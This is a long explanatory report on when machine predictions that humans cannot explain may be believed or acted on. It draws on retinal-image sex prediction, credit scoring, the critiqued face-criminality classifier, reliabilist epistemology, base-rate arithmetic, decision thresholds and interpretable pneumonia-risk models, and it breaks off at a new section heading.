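# When it is acceptable to learn from or act on machine predictions that go beyond human intuition

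## What it means for a prediction to go beyond human intuition

A machine-learning model finds patterns in a large set of past examples and uses them to make predictions about new cases, such as whether a patient has a disease or a borrower will repay a loan. Some of these are patterns that no person would have thought to look for, and experts may be unable to explain them afterwards. Philosophers, lawyers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about when it is acceptable to believe such a prediction, try to learn from it, or use it to make a decision about someone.

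Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, are one of the clearest cases. Eye doctors have examined retinas since the middle of the nineteenth century without learning to tell a man's from a woman's. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups of patients. In both groups, the networks distinguished men from women with an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.97. This means that the networks' scores would put a randomly chosen man and woman in the right order 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

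Models can predict sex from retinal photographs, but an AUC of 0.97 is close to the best case, and other groups of patients have produced lower figures. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, built a similar model without writing code and reached an AUC of 0.93. Its accuracy was 86.5% on photographs from the British health study that supplied its training data, and 78.6% on 252 photographs from a London eye hospital. For eyes with damage at the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, it was 69.4%. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got an AUC of 0.80 from retinal photographs in a mixed population of clinic patients.

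The claim that doctors cannot do the same once rested mostly on what specialists said. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested it in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* with 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts.

Researchers only partly know which features the networks use. Poplin and colleagues produced attention maps, which shade the parts of an image that weigh most in a prediction, and for sex the shading fell mainly on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A doctor can't learn from such a map what to look for there, and the maps came from smaller, weaker networks than the ones that scored 0.97. In an earlier preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used such maps as hints to list features that might differ between the sexes, then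 measured those features on 400 fresh images. On average, men's retinas had slightly more branches in their blood vessels and a slightly darker area around the optic disc. The differences were between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation, so the two sexes overlap almost entirely on any one feature. Still, the 26 ophthalmologists improved a great deal after the researchers trained them on features found through the model. A 2026 paper, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still calls the features responsible for the prediction elusive.

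### Four complaints about models

A loan applicant rejected by a computer model may object that she cannot understand the decision, and she could mean several things by that. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) adapt a scheme by the sociologist Jenna Burrell to distinguish four complaints that critics of algorithms often conflate.

One complaint is that the lender may hide its use of a model or refuse to describe it. Another is that understanding the model takes specialist knowledge, so publishing the source code does little for an applicant who cannot read code. Both problems can arise without machine learning. A bank could keep a paper rulebook secret, or write it in legal language that few customers can follow. Disclosure addresses the secrecy, and an expert adviser can make up for an applicant's lack of expertise.

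Disclosure and training don't help much when a model is *inscrutable*, meaning its rules are too many, too complex and too dependent on one another for a person to follow. Selbst and Barocas tie this to a modest kind of understanding, which is being able to run the model in one's head and say what output a given input would produce. That is easiest when each factor moves the result steadily in one direction, when small changes in the input make small changes in the output, and when there are few factors. An American credit-scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described around 1980 failed the first two conditions. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had been there between six months and about a year and a half got 30, and those between a year and a half and about three and a half years got 27. The score didn't return to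 39 until applicants had lived there for seven and a half years. A patient reader can cope with one such rule by consulting the table. The retina network of Poplin and colleagues had 22 million adjustable numbers, and its best results came from averaging ten networks. Nobody can trace a prediction through that by hand.

The remaining complaint is that a pattern is *nonintuitive*, meaning that people can state it clearly but can find no sensible reason for it. This is different from a result that surprises people only until somebody explains it, and from one that is the opposite of what they expected. Taylor's example is also nonintuitive. Anyone can read the rule about length of residence, but it is hard to say why a newcomer should be a better risk than someone who has been settled for three years.

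A simple rule can therefore be hard to make sense of. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) studied about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that delivered first and collected payment later. Of the customers with a credit score, 0.94% defaulted. Roughly 1% of customers made a typing error when entering their email address, and 5.09% of them defaulted. Customers who typed their name and delivery address entirely in lower case defaulted more than twice as often as those who used capitals. A model using ten such variables, all of which the shop could record at almost no cost, had an AUC of 69.6% (the same measure as before, written as a percentage), compared with 68.3% for the credit bureau's score.

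Each of these rules fits on one line, but what they mean is less clear. A typing error could be a sign of haste, carelessness, or a fraudster making up addresses. The shop also sent its first payment reminder only by email, so some customers who mistyped their address may never have received it. Berg and colleagues suggest that such variables stand in for income, character and reputation, but do not try to settle on a single explanation. People can usually think of some explanation, so whether a prediction is "nonintuitive" is a matter of degree and depends on who is judging.

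Inscrutability and nonintuitiveness can occur together or separately. An inscrutable model may use only sensible medical facts but combine them in a way nobody can follow, while a one-line rule about capital letters is nonintuitive even though it is easy to follow. In the rest of this report, an *unexplained prediction* is one that comes from an inscrutable model or rests on a nonintuitive pattern.

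A broader word, *opaque*, covers any model or process whose relevant steps are unknown to the person relying on it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the elements that bear on whether its result deserves belief. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements. Humphreys thought most computer simulations were essentially opaque to humans because the calculations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to check.

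Under this definition, opacity is relative to a person. A credit model can be opaque to the applicant but clear to the engineer who built it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow opacity" to distinguish it from cases where the experts don't understand the model either. The definition also leaves open which elements are relevant. Humphreys notes a long-standing dispute over whether users of a scientific instrument have to know how it works inside to know that its readings are accurate. Someone who thinks a good record of accuracy is enough to justify a reading will count very little of the mechanism as relevant, while someone who wants the reasons behind a result will count most of it. Müller prefers a later version of the definition, by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, which refers directly to the steps of the justification. This makes the purpose of the concept clearer,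 but people can still disagree about what a justification has to contain.

### Predictions, decisions and what people do with them

A prediction is a statement about what is or will be true, such as that a loan applicant has a 12% chance of defaulting. A decision is what someone does in response, and the person the decision is about is the *decision-subject*, here the applicant. No prediction settles a decision alone, because the lender still has to choose how much risk to accept and what to offer applicants above and below that level.

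Selbst and Barocas illustrate this with three lenders who use the same predictions of default differently. One lender refuses everybody whose predicted risk is above 50%. A local credit union sends applicants between 40% and 60% to a loan officer, who makes the final choice. A predatory lender uses the predictions to find good borrowers in poorly served neighbourhoods and charges them more than their risk warrants. This last practice is wrong however accurate the model is, and a critic can say so without knowing how the model works. They also cite the real case of Chicago's list of the 400 people whom a model ranked most likely to be involved in violent crime within a year. The city sought money for the scheme by saying it would offer these people social services, but in the end it only put them under surveillance. A critic can object to the surveillance without objecting to the ranking.

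*Acting* on a prediction also differs from *learning* from it. Delavari and colleagues took the retina model's success as a clue that something in the eye differed between the sexes, formed guesses about what it was, and tested them on new images. A wrong guess would have wasted some of their time. When a hospital or a bank acts on an unexplained prediction, much of the harm from a mistake falls on the person the decision is about, who may never find out about it. The retina case is unusually harmless. As Korot and colleagues point out, predicting sex from a retina has no clinical use, and anyone who doubts a prediction can usually look up the answer in the patient's file. A lender deciding on a loan today can't look up whether the applicant will default next year.

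### Measuring how good a prediction is

Claims that a model is "90% accurate" can mislead badly, as this example shows. Suppose a model tests people for a disease and gives each a positive or negative result. Its *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease who test positive, is 90%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of people without the disease who test positive, is 5%. The *base rate*, the share of people in the tested group who have the disease, is 1%. For 10,000 people, the results are as follows:

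| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 people with a positive result, 90 are ill. So a positive result is right about 15% of the time, although the test catches nine out of ten sick people and wrongly flags only one healthy person in twenty. There are so many more healthy people that even a small share of them outnumbers the sick. In general, with sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of positive results that are right is

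*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

About 67% of the same test's positive results are correct if the base rate rises to 10%, but fewer than 2% are correct if it falls to 0.1%.

The test is still useful, because a positive result raises a person's chance of having the disease from 1% to 15%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.1%. Whether 15% is enough depends on the decision. It may justify a cheap and painless second test, but it would be a terrible basis for surgery, since 495 of the 585 patients who test positive would be healthy.

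The AUC for this test is about 0.93 (counting ties as half right) whatever the base rate, so it does not reveal the problem. It compares one sick person with one healthy person and ignores how many there are of each. The retina model of Korot and colleagues had a false-positive rate of 16.4%, over three times that of the imaginary test, yet 87.3% of its positive results were right. A positive result there meant "woman", and 56% of the people in the validation set were women. Someone who expected positive results for a rare disease to be right as often would be badly mistaken.

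Many models give a probability instead of a yes or a no. Such a model is *calibrated* if, among all the people to whom it gives a 15% chance of having a condition, about 15% have it, and likewise for every other probability it gives. At a base rate of 1%, the disease test would be calibrated if it labelled each positive result "15%" and each negative result "0.1%". Labelling the positive results "90%" because the test has 90% sensitivity would be a serious error. Calibration also depends on where people use the model. In a clinic where 10% of the patients have the disease, the "15%" label would be far too low, even though the test was the same. A calibrated model can also be useless. If a model gave every person in the original group a 1% chance, it would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a doctor distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

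### Two default rules for strange patterns

When people inspect the patterns used by a model that has passed its statistical tests, some will look obviously right and some obviously wrong. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for pneumonia patients had learned to associate asthma with a *lower* risk of death. The pattern was in the data because patients with asthma went to hospital sooner and got more urgent care. Using it to decide who needs that care would have been dangerous, and anybody who knew a little medicine could see that something was wrong.

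Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the odd factor had been skin cancer. Doctors have no obvious explanation for a link between skin cancer and surviving pneumonia, but they also have no good grounds for calling it a fluke. Selbst and Barocas also cite a study which found that workers stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer. Installing a browser may be a sign of initiative, or the connection may be a coincidence. Selbst and Barocas argue that intuition gives little help with patterns like these, so people fall back on one of two default rules.

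The permissive rule is to keep a pattern unless it looks wrong. Selbst and Barocas find it in technical work like Caruana's, where experts inspect a model and remove only what they have reason to think is a mistake. The restrictive rule, which they find among legal scholars, is to discard a pattern unless it looks right. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model picks applicants by their taste in music, which correlates with both job performance and membership in a group that discrimination law protects. If nobody can say why musical taste should matter to the job, they would presume that the model is picking people by group unless the employer proves otherwise. Pauline Kim, who discusses the browser example, would make a model unlawful if it relies on a connection that nobody can explain and disadvantages a protected group.

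The permissive rule keeps the skin-cancer pattern in the model, and the restrictive rule removes it. Keeping strange patterns risks letting in flukes and hidden errors, while removing them risks discarding true discoveries, which are a large part of the reason for using machine learning. The evidence about the pattern can be the same in both cases, so the choice between the rules has to rest on something else, such as which mistake is worse and who would suffer from it. The two legal proposals are narrower than the general restrictive rule. Both concern models that may work against a protected group, so someone could accept them and still allow an odd pattern in a model that forecasts demand for umbrellas.

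The main views on unexplained predictions differ here. Some people hold that *reliability*, a process's tendency to give correct outputs in the conditions where it is used, is enough to justify relying on it, and that also asking for an explanation adds little. Others would let a model use only patterns that people can understand. A third group puts the decision-subject first and holds that a bank or hospital owes her reasons she can examine and dispute, which a record of accuracy cannot replace. Selbst and Barocas would have developers document the choices that went into a model, so that outsiders can judge whether those choices and the resulting decisions are defensible. People with any of these views could accept that the retina model works, but they would disagree about what a lender with an equally accurate and equally unexplained model of default may do to the next applicant.

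## The view that proven reliability is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood how it worked. They have given lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than fifty years, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Few people think the patients should have waited for an explanation. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used cases like these to argue that doctors may rely on an unexplained prediction if careful tests have shown it is accurate. Even *"Just" accuracy?*, which argues that AI should be explainable when it helps to allocate medical resources, accepts that doctors often can't say why a treatment works, and that this doesn't change what their patients are entitled to.

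Critics of opaque models often think of fields like bridge-building, where an engineer can explain from the properties of steel and the weight of traffic why a bridge will stand. It then seems fair to expect a similar explanation from a doctor, or from a doctor's software. London replies that medicine knows far less about causes than engineering does, and that plausible explanations have often misled doctors. If so, a good trial is better evidence than a good explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because, in theory, removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A got more lung cancer and died more often than the comparison group. About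 half of all drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail there, although most have a respectable theory of why they should work.

Doctors are also fairly opaque. When a doctor judges how a patient's age or other illnesses will change the effect of a treatment, she relies on associations that she may be unable to state and that nobody has tested. A hospital that picks a simpler but less accurate model over an opaque one will miss some diagnoses it could have made, so London calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. That is a practical reason to build interpretable systems, since a model can't help patients if doctors ignore it, but it doesn't show that the opaque model's predictions are less worthy of belief.

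London wants hospitals to use a model only if it has something like a drug's licence for one specific task, granted after tests on several sets of data and a trial against ordinary care, with further checks once it is in use. The pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death was right about patients who receive standard care, so it could have helped a hospital find those whom that care was failing, but not decide who could do without it. London concludes that people should test a model for the exact decision they mean to make with it, which they can do without seeing inside it. Someone still has to notice that finding patients who need better care is a different task from deciding who needs less, though, and in this case researchers noticed because they could see the pattern the model had learned.

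The comparison with drugs has its own problems. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* suggests that a model is more like a radiography machine, which only specialists may operate because it can fail in ways that its operator has to control. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, notes a more worrying difference, which is that researchers often expect a drug's effect in a trial to carry over to ordinary clinics, whereas a model can do badly even in another hospital in the same city. Neither objection shows that explanations are necessary, because hospitals could train operators and repeat the tests locally. But proving a model reliable would then take much more work than the example of aspirin suggests.

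### Computational reliabilism

London's argument depends on the state of medical knowledge. The philosopher Juan Durán has developed a version, which he calls computational reliabilism, that covers algorithms of all kinds. It builds on *reliabilism*, a theory of knowledge associated with Alvin Goldman. In this theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. For instance, people are justified in believing what they see in good light even if they know nothing about optics.

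*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) defines justified belief in an algorithm's output in much the same way. A person is justified in believing the output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it, and a system is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. Durán also allows outputs that are "scientifically valid" or that represent the world accurately, to avoid taking sides in a debate about truth in science. The system includes both the code and how people design, test, use and maintain it.

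The main rival view is that people should justify an output by showing how the algorithm reached it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that this often only raises the same problem again. Suppose a hospital has an opaque model that classifies skin cancers, and adds a second program which reports that a mole's size, shape and colour led to the result. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the second program, which is also complicated and may leave out variables that mattered. Checking it would take a third program, and so on. At some point she has to accept a program because it has proved reliable, and she could have accepted the first one on the same grounds. This is a good argument against relying on add-on explanations, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough to follow unaided.

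Reliability can mean a track record, which is the share of past outputs that were right. It can also mean a propensity to be right, which is the sense Durán prefers: the system would usually give true outputs over a suitable range of cases, including new ones. A thermometer stuck at 37°C that a nurse has used only on healthy people has an excellent record but no propensity to be right, because it would give the same reading for someone with a fever. A new thermometer from a good factory has no record but may still be reliable in the second sense.

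Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán lists signs that a system has one, called reliability indicators, and sorts them into three types. The first is *technical performance*, which covers accuracy, error rates and the quality of the testing. For example, a team whose program predicts how a disease will progress could compare the predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, failed on technical performance. Its makers had not tested its software properly, and it gave patients overdoses of radiation.

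*Computer-based scientific practice*, the next type, concerns how well a system fits with established knowledge and expert judgement. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched a network of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a twin system that suggests the same drug from patterns in data alone. Researchers would not be justified in taking the twin's suggestion at face value, but they could come to believe it after fitting it into what they knew about COVID-19 and running clinical trials.

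Durán calls the remaining type the *social construction of reliability*, the process of debate and replication through which a community accepts or rejects a system's outputs. After the baricitinib announcement, for example, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses such as herpes, which would endanger patients with poor immune systems. The team behind the discovery largely accepted the warning, and research on the drug continued with a clearer idea of who should not take it.

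The indicators come in degrees and can conflict, and Durán admits that he has no general method for ranking or weighing them. This makes the theory more useful as a checklist than as a test that a system passes or fails. The theory also leaves open what to conclude when a system does very well on one type of indicator and badly on the others.

### A classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's test case is a system of that kind. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, defend their attempt to train programs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55. Of the 730 men labelled as criminals, 330 were wanted suspects whose pictures the authorities had published, and a city police department supplied the photographs of the rest. The other 1,126 photographs came from the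 web.

The best program, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.954, so it would rank a random "criminal" above a random "non-criminal" about 95% of the time. Durán takes this to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but its accuracy, which is a different measure, was 89.5%. A program that called every man a non-criminal would have been 61% accurate.

Wu and Zhang expected disbelief and tried to disprove their own result. They gave the photographs random labels and trained the programs again, and accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as tossing a coin. So the programs had not succeeded just by memorising a small set of pictures. But the test can't show what they had learned. If the programs had been telling police photographs from web photographs, random labels would have lowered accuracy just as much, because each label would have covered a mixture of the two.

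Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, suspect that this is what happened. Every "criminal" picture came from the authorities and every "non-criminal" picture from the web, so any consistent difference between the two sources would separate the groups perfectly. A network that used such a difference would have found a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts well in the test data for reasons unrelated to what is being predicted. A similar study by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97% accuracy, shows the problem even more plainly. Its criminal pictures were police mugshots copied from paper prints with one type of camera, while its non-criminal pictures were photographs of live people from five other collections, stored in a different file format. One of the two researchers later told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed to retract the study.

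The case against Wu and Zhang is a little less clear-cut. They added visible noise to the pictures to drown out traces of particular cameras, and the network was still right 77% of the time. Simpler programs that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth were right between 79% and 84% of the time. That result is harder to dismiss, since the camera does not change where those points are on a man's face.

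Most of the non-criminal portraits in Wu and Zhang's study were taken by organisations such as estate agents and law firms for their websites, where people often smile. One of the measurements that best separated the groups was the angle between the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. Smiling widens this angle, which was on average 19.6% smaller for the criminals. Wu and Zhang reply that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, only a somewhat more relaxed look, but they concede that they had not controlled for faint expressions. They also could not control for social class, and they expect that accuracy would drop if they did.

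They also strongly oppose any practical use of the classifier. They estimate that a man it flags has only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. This estimate uses the same formula as for the imaginary disease test, with a sensitivity of 89%, a false-positive rate of 7% and a crime rate of 0.36%.

Durán goes further and says that Wu and Zhang have no justification for believing someone is a criminal based on his face, however accurate their program is. Durán calls the program "just a bunch of data analysis" because it sorts people into "criminal" and "non-criminal" without any connection to research on the psychology of crime, its social causes or the laws that define it.

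It is hard to see how a reliabilist can say that. If the classifier kept being right about new men, photographed with the same camera in the same room, it would be a reliable system. By Durán's definition, people would then be justified in believing its outputs, whether or not anyone had a theory of why it worked. A connection to theory might be only *evidence* that a system is reliable, in which case enough good testing could replace it. If it is a separate requirement, then reliability is not enough. Durán's definition fits the first reading, but his verdict on Wu and Zhang seems closer to the second.

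The first reading seems better, and the retina model shows why. Eye doctors had no theory that predicted its success, but the result was believable because photographs of both sexes came from the same sources, each patient's sex was on record, and the model also worked on another group of patients. Wu and Zhang's study lacked all three. The two cases differ mostly in the design of their tests, which a reliabilist can take into account.

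Bowyer and colleagues also argue that no such classifier could ever work. They imagine five photographs of one man, taken before he thinks of committing a crime, while he is planning it, after he has done it, during his prison sentence, and after his release. Nothing in his face changes at the moment he becomes a criminal, so there is no sensible way to label the pictures. This rules out a classifier that is always right, but not a weak statistical link, which could arise if, say, poorer men looked different in photographs and were also more likely to be convicted. The argument from the source of the photographs is stronger because it explains Wu and Zhang's results.

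So a reliabilist can reject the face classifier without a theory of crime, but still needs some background understanding. Somebody had to know where the photographs came from, how people pose for a company website, and that a wanted suspect may be innocent. None of this can be learned from an AUC of 0.954. People can rely on a proven model without understanding how it works, as long as somebody understands the evidence that it is reliable.

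### Rare but serious errors

A system can also pass a well-designed test and still, on rare occasions, make a terrible mistake. Humphreys, the philosopher who defined epistemic opacity, argued in a 2020 talk that this is a basic problem for reliabilism. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, reports the objection and tries to answer it. Humphreys describes "statistically insignificant but serious errors", which are too rare to change a system's success rate but bad enough that people should stop treating it as a source of knowledge. For example, a face-recognition program that has always identified the right suspects might place an innocent person at the scene of a murder. Its success rate would barely change, yet it seems wrong for an expert witness to keep relying on it as before.

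Durán first distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error is a one-off, such as a passing fault in a calculation, and Durán regards it as bad luck that is not evidence about the system's reliability. People should run the program at least twice under similar conditions to find out which kind of error has occurred. If the same serious error happens again, it is almost certainly systematic.

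The test is sound but doesn't achieve much. Many trained models give the same answer every time they receive the same input, so a mistake that comes from what the model has learned will always come back. The errors that worry critics are mostly of this sort, and for these Durán has different replies, depending on what was wrong with the grounds for trusting the system:

- The grounds may hold only under certain conditions. If a face-recognition program was reliable until people began to wear surgical masks, its users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or someone adapts the program. They need not give up on it for good.
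- The grounds may have been wrong from the start, as when Wu and Zhang relied on predictive accuracy alone. People may keep using an indicator only until a better one becomes available that undermines it.
- Something may be missing that nobody thought of. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman as a likely misuser because the prescriptions for her pets were in her name. Here Durán relies on the community of users and researchers to catch the error, for instance by checking the patient's medical history, and allows their judgement to override the other indicators.

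The reply about missing grounds concedes the most. Durán calls it a partial return to a human-centred approach, and accepts that people can check outputs only in critical cases, because checking every one would defeat the purpose of the system. But the woman's score looked like any other. A doctor would have to suspect that something was wrong before looking into it, and would then need to know something about how the system counts prescriptions.

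Durán also doubts that his conditions cover every case, and fairly complains that Humphreys seems to expect more certainty than any theory of knowledge could provide. Some of the examples may also have a simpler answer. The European rocket Ariane 5 destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because software from the older Ariane 4 had too little space to store the number for the rocket's horizontal speed. The software had a good track record on the Ariane 4, but it would have failed on any flight that fast, so it never had a propensity to be right on the new rocket. Durán's preferred definition therefore deals with this case without extra conditions.

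Errors that really are rare, like one false identification in a million, barely change how likely the next output is to be true, but they do change how much harm people risk by acting on it. Humphreys's objection is most convincing as a point about action. Durán and Jongsma had already conceded something close to it in 2021, when they wrote that reliable knowledge is "necessary but not sufficient" to justify what a doctor does.

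### Who uses the output, and what is at stake

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but want to amend it to account for action. They worked on KIARA, a project developing a robot that police and rescue workers can send into places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot recognises objects and draws a map of radiation levels. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to its software, and the officer at the controls has no way to check their work.

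Their first amendment is that reliability is a property of the whole process that leads to a person's belief, so it depends on who the person is. Suppose the robot's screen shows the label "door, 100%". A developer knows that such scores can be wrong and treats the label with some caution, while an untrained officer may take it as certain. Both see the same output, but only the developer forms beliefs from it reliably. Similarly, the radiation map is designed for radiation from solid objects, and an officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory where the source is not solid. Testing the software alone would not show how often its users form false beliefs.

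Schmidt and Blatt also point out that nobody has said how reliable is reliable enough. True beliefs should at least outnumber false ones, but that standard is far too low for a medical diagnosis or a radiation map. They argue that the standard should rise with the moral stakes, and they use an example from the theory of knowledge. A man who wants to pay in a cheque sees a long queue at his bank on a Friday and decides to come back the next day, because he remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays. If a delay would cost him a small fine, most people would say he knows the bank will be open, but if a delay would be disastrous, many would say he doesn't know and ought to check, even though his evidence is the same.

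Philosophers call this idea pragmatic encroachment, and not all of them accept it. Some think the man knows just as much in both cases, and that the stakes affect only what he should do. The disagreement matters less for someone deciding whether to use a model, since both sides would tell the man to check the opening hours when he has a lot to lose.

Most users can't judge any of this for themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt's last amendment is that users must usually rely on certifiers, independent bodies that test systems against agreed standards. They think such trust is reasonable mainly in liberal democracies, where free speech helps to expose certifiers who do a bad job. A certifier would have to examine both the machine and the training of its users. It would also need a construction model, their term for a document that lists the system's main parts, important design choices, and the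 problems its developers foresee. This is a real retreat from the claim that reliability makes transparency unnecessary, because somebody has to know enough about the system's design to guess where it might go wrong, even if nobody has to trace an individual prediction through it.

### How likely is likely enough

Schmidt and Blatt give no formula for how the bar rises with the stakes, but standard decision theory has one for a simple choice between acting and not acting. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has cancer, and suppose that her doctor must decide whether to do a biopsy. The doctor could biopsy a healthy patient (a false positive) or miss a cancer (a false negative). Let *C*<sub>fp</sub> and *C*<sub>fn</sub> measure how much worse each mistake is than the right decision would have been, using the same unit for both.

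If the doctor does the biopsy, it turns out to be needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>fp</sub>. If she doesn't, she misses a cancer with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pC*<sub>fn</sub>. The biopsy is the better choice when

*pC*<sub>fn</sub> > (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>fp</sub>,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*<sub>fp</sub> / (*C*<sub>fp</sub> + *C*<sub>fn</sub>).

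If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold for doing a biopsy is a cancer probability of 1/(1 + 20), or about 4.8%. Among 21 patients exactly at that threshold, one has cancer on average, and the 20 needless biopsies done to find her are together as bad as missing her cancer.

Suppose the earlier test with 90% sensitivity was for this cancer. At a base rate of 1%, a positive result meant a 15% chance of disease, which is well above the 4.8% threshold, so the doctor should do the biopsy. At a base rate of 0.1%, a positive result meant a chance of less than 2%, so she should not. If the next step were an operation, and missing the cancer were only twice as bad as operating on a healthy person, the threshold would be 33%, and even a 15% chance would be too low to operate.

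The formula supports London and Durán in one way, because it does not depend on whether anyone can explain the prediction, though it does require *p* to be calibrated. It also shows that "true most of the time" is the wrong standard for acting. A doctor who orders a biopsy when the chance of cancer is 5% is right to do so, even though she will find nothing 19 times out of 20. She needs to be justified in believing that the patient has a 5% chance of cancer, not that the patient has cancer.

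However, someone has to judge how bad each kind of error is. A patient who dreads biopsies may think that a missed cancer is only ten times as bad as a needless biopsy, which would raise her threshold for having one to about 9%. No amount of testing can show that she is mistaken, which is one reason a reliable prediction doesn't settle what her doctor should do. The 4.39% chance that a man flagged by the face classifier is a criminal falls just short of the figure that would justify a biopsy, but it is far too low to justify punishment. If punishing an innocent man is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, and many people would say that a man's face is no grounds for punishing him at any probability.

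The formula also adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. This matters little in the biopsy case, because the same patient faces both the risk of a needless procedure and the risk of a missed cancer. But when a hospital has fewer beds than patients, a mistake in one patient's favour can deprive another of a bed. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that sharing medical resources fairly therefore requires more than accurate predictions.

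With loans, the two mistakes fall on different parties. Suppose a default costs a lender nine times as much as turning away a good customer. Counting only its own losses, the lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 10%, including an applicant with a 12% risk. But if a good customer who is turned away loses twice as much as the lender does, the total loss from refusing her is three units, against nine for a default. Counting both parties' losses raises the threshold to 25%, so the applicant with a 12% risk should get the loan.

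## The view that only understandable patterns may be used

A model can pass every test of accuracy and still give a hospital the wrong risk to compare with a threshold. The best-known example is the link between asthma and surviving pneumonia, which researchers first noticed in the mid-1990s during a large project to predict which patients would die. The plan was to admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for people at low risk, safer.

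*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers chose logistic regression over neural networks because they thought the networks too risky to use on patients, although the networks made the best predictions. Logistic regression is a simple method that gives each factor a weight and adds the results. On one set of records it had an AUC of 0.77, against 0.86 for the neural networks.

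Their reason came from another system they were testing, which was less accurate but produced if-then rules that people could read. One of the rules was the asthma pattern. It was true in the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average. A hospital that used the prediction to choose whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk.

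Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received intensive care too. The model estimated

P(death | the patient's features, usual care),

while the hospital needed to know

P(death | the patient's features, treatment at home).

A trial could measure the second probability only by sending seriously ill people home. Changing patients' care just to get better data is usually unethical, as Caruana and colleagues point out, so medical knowledge was the only safe check.

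The researchers knew how to correct the networks for asthma, for instance by removing it from the records and retraining the networks. But they had found the asthma rule only because a different system had printed it, and the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had seen. For example, if pregnant women also received especially urgent care, a network might have recommended sending them home.

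Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that people can read. It predicts the log-odds of death, which is the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, as a sum:

log-odds = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + *g*(age, cancer) + …

Here *b* is a starting value, each *f* depends on one feature, and each *g* depends on a pair. A doctor can view every term as a graph or a coloured chart. A fever above 41.5°C, for instance, adds at least one point. One point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a patient's risk from the average of 10.9% to about 25%.

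This model had 56 terms and an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than the 0.849 of the best inscrutable model in the comparison. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of the same work, it was also as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but a doctor could remove or redraw that term. Its graphs also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death, probably because those patients received earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody had recognised these patterns in the original study, even though some of its models were readable, so a readable model helps only if someone looks at the right part of it and knows enough to question what it shows.

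### The argument from many good models

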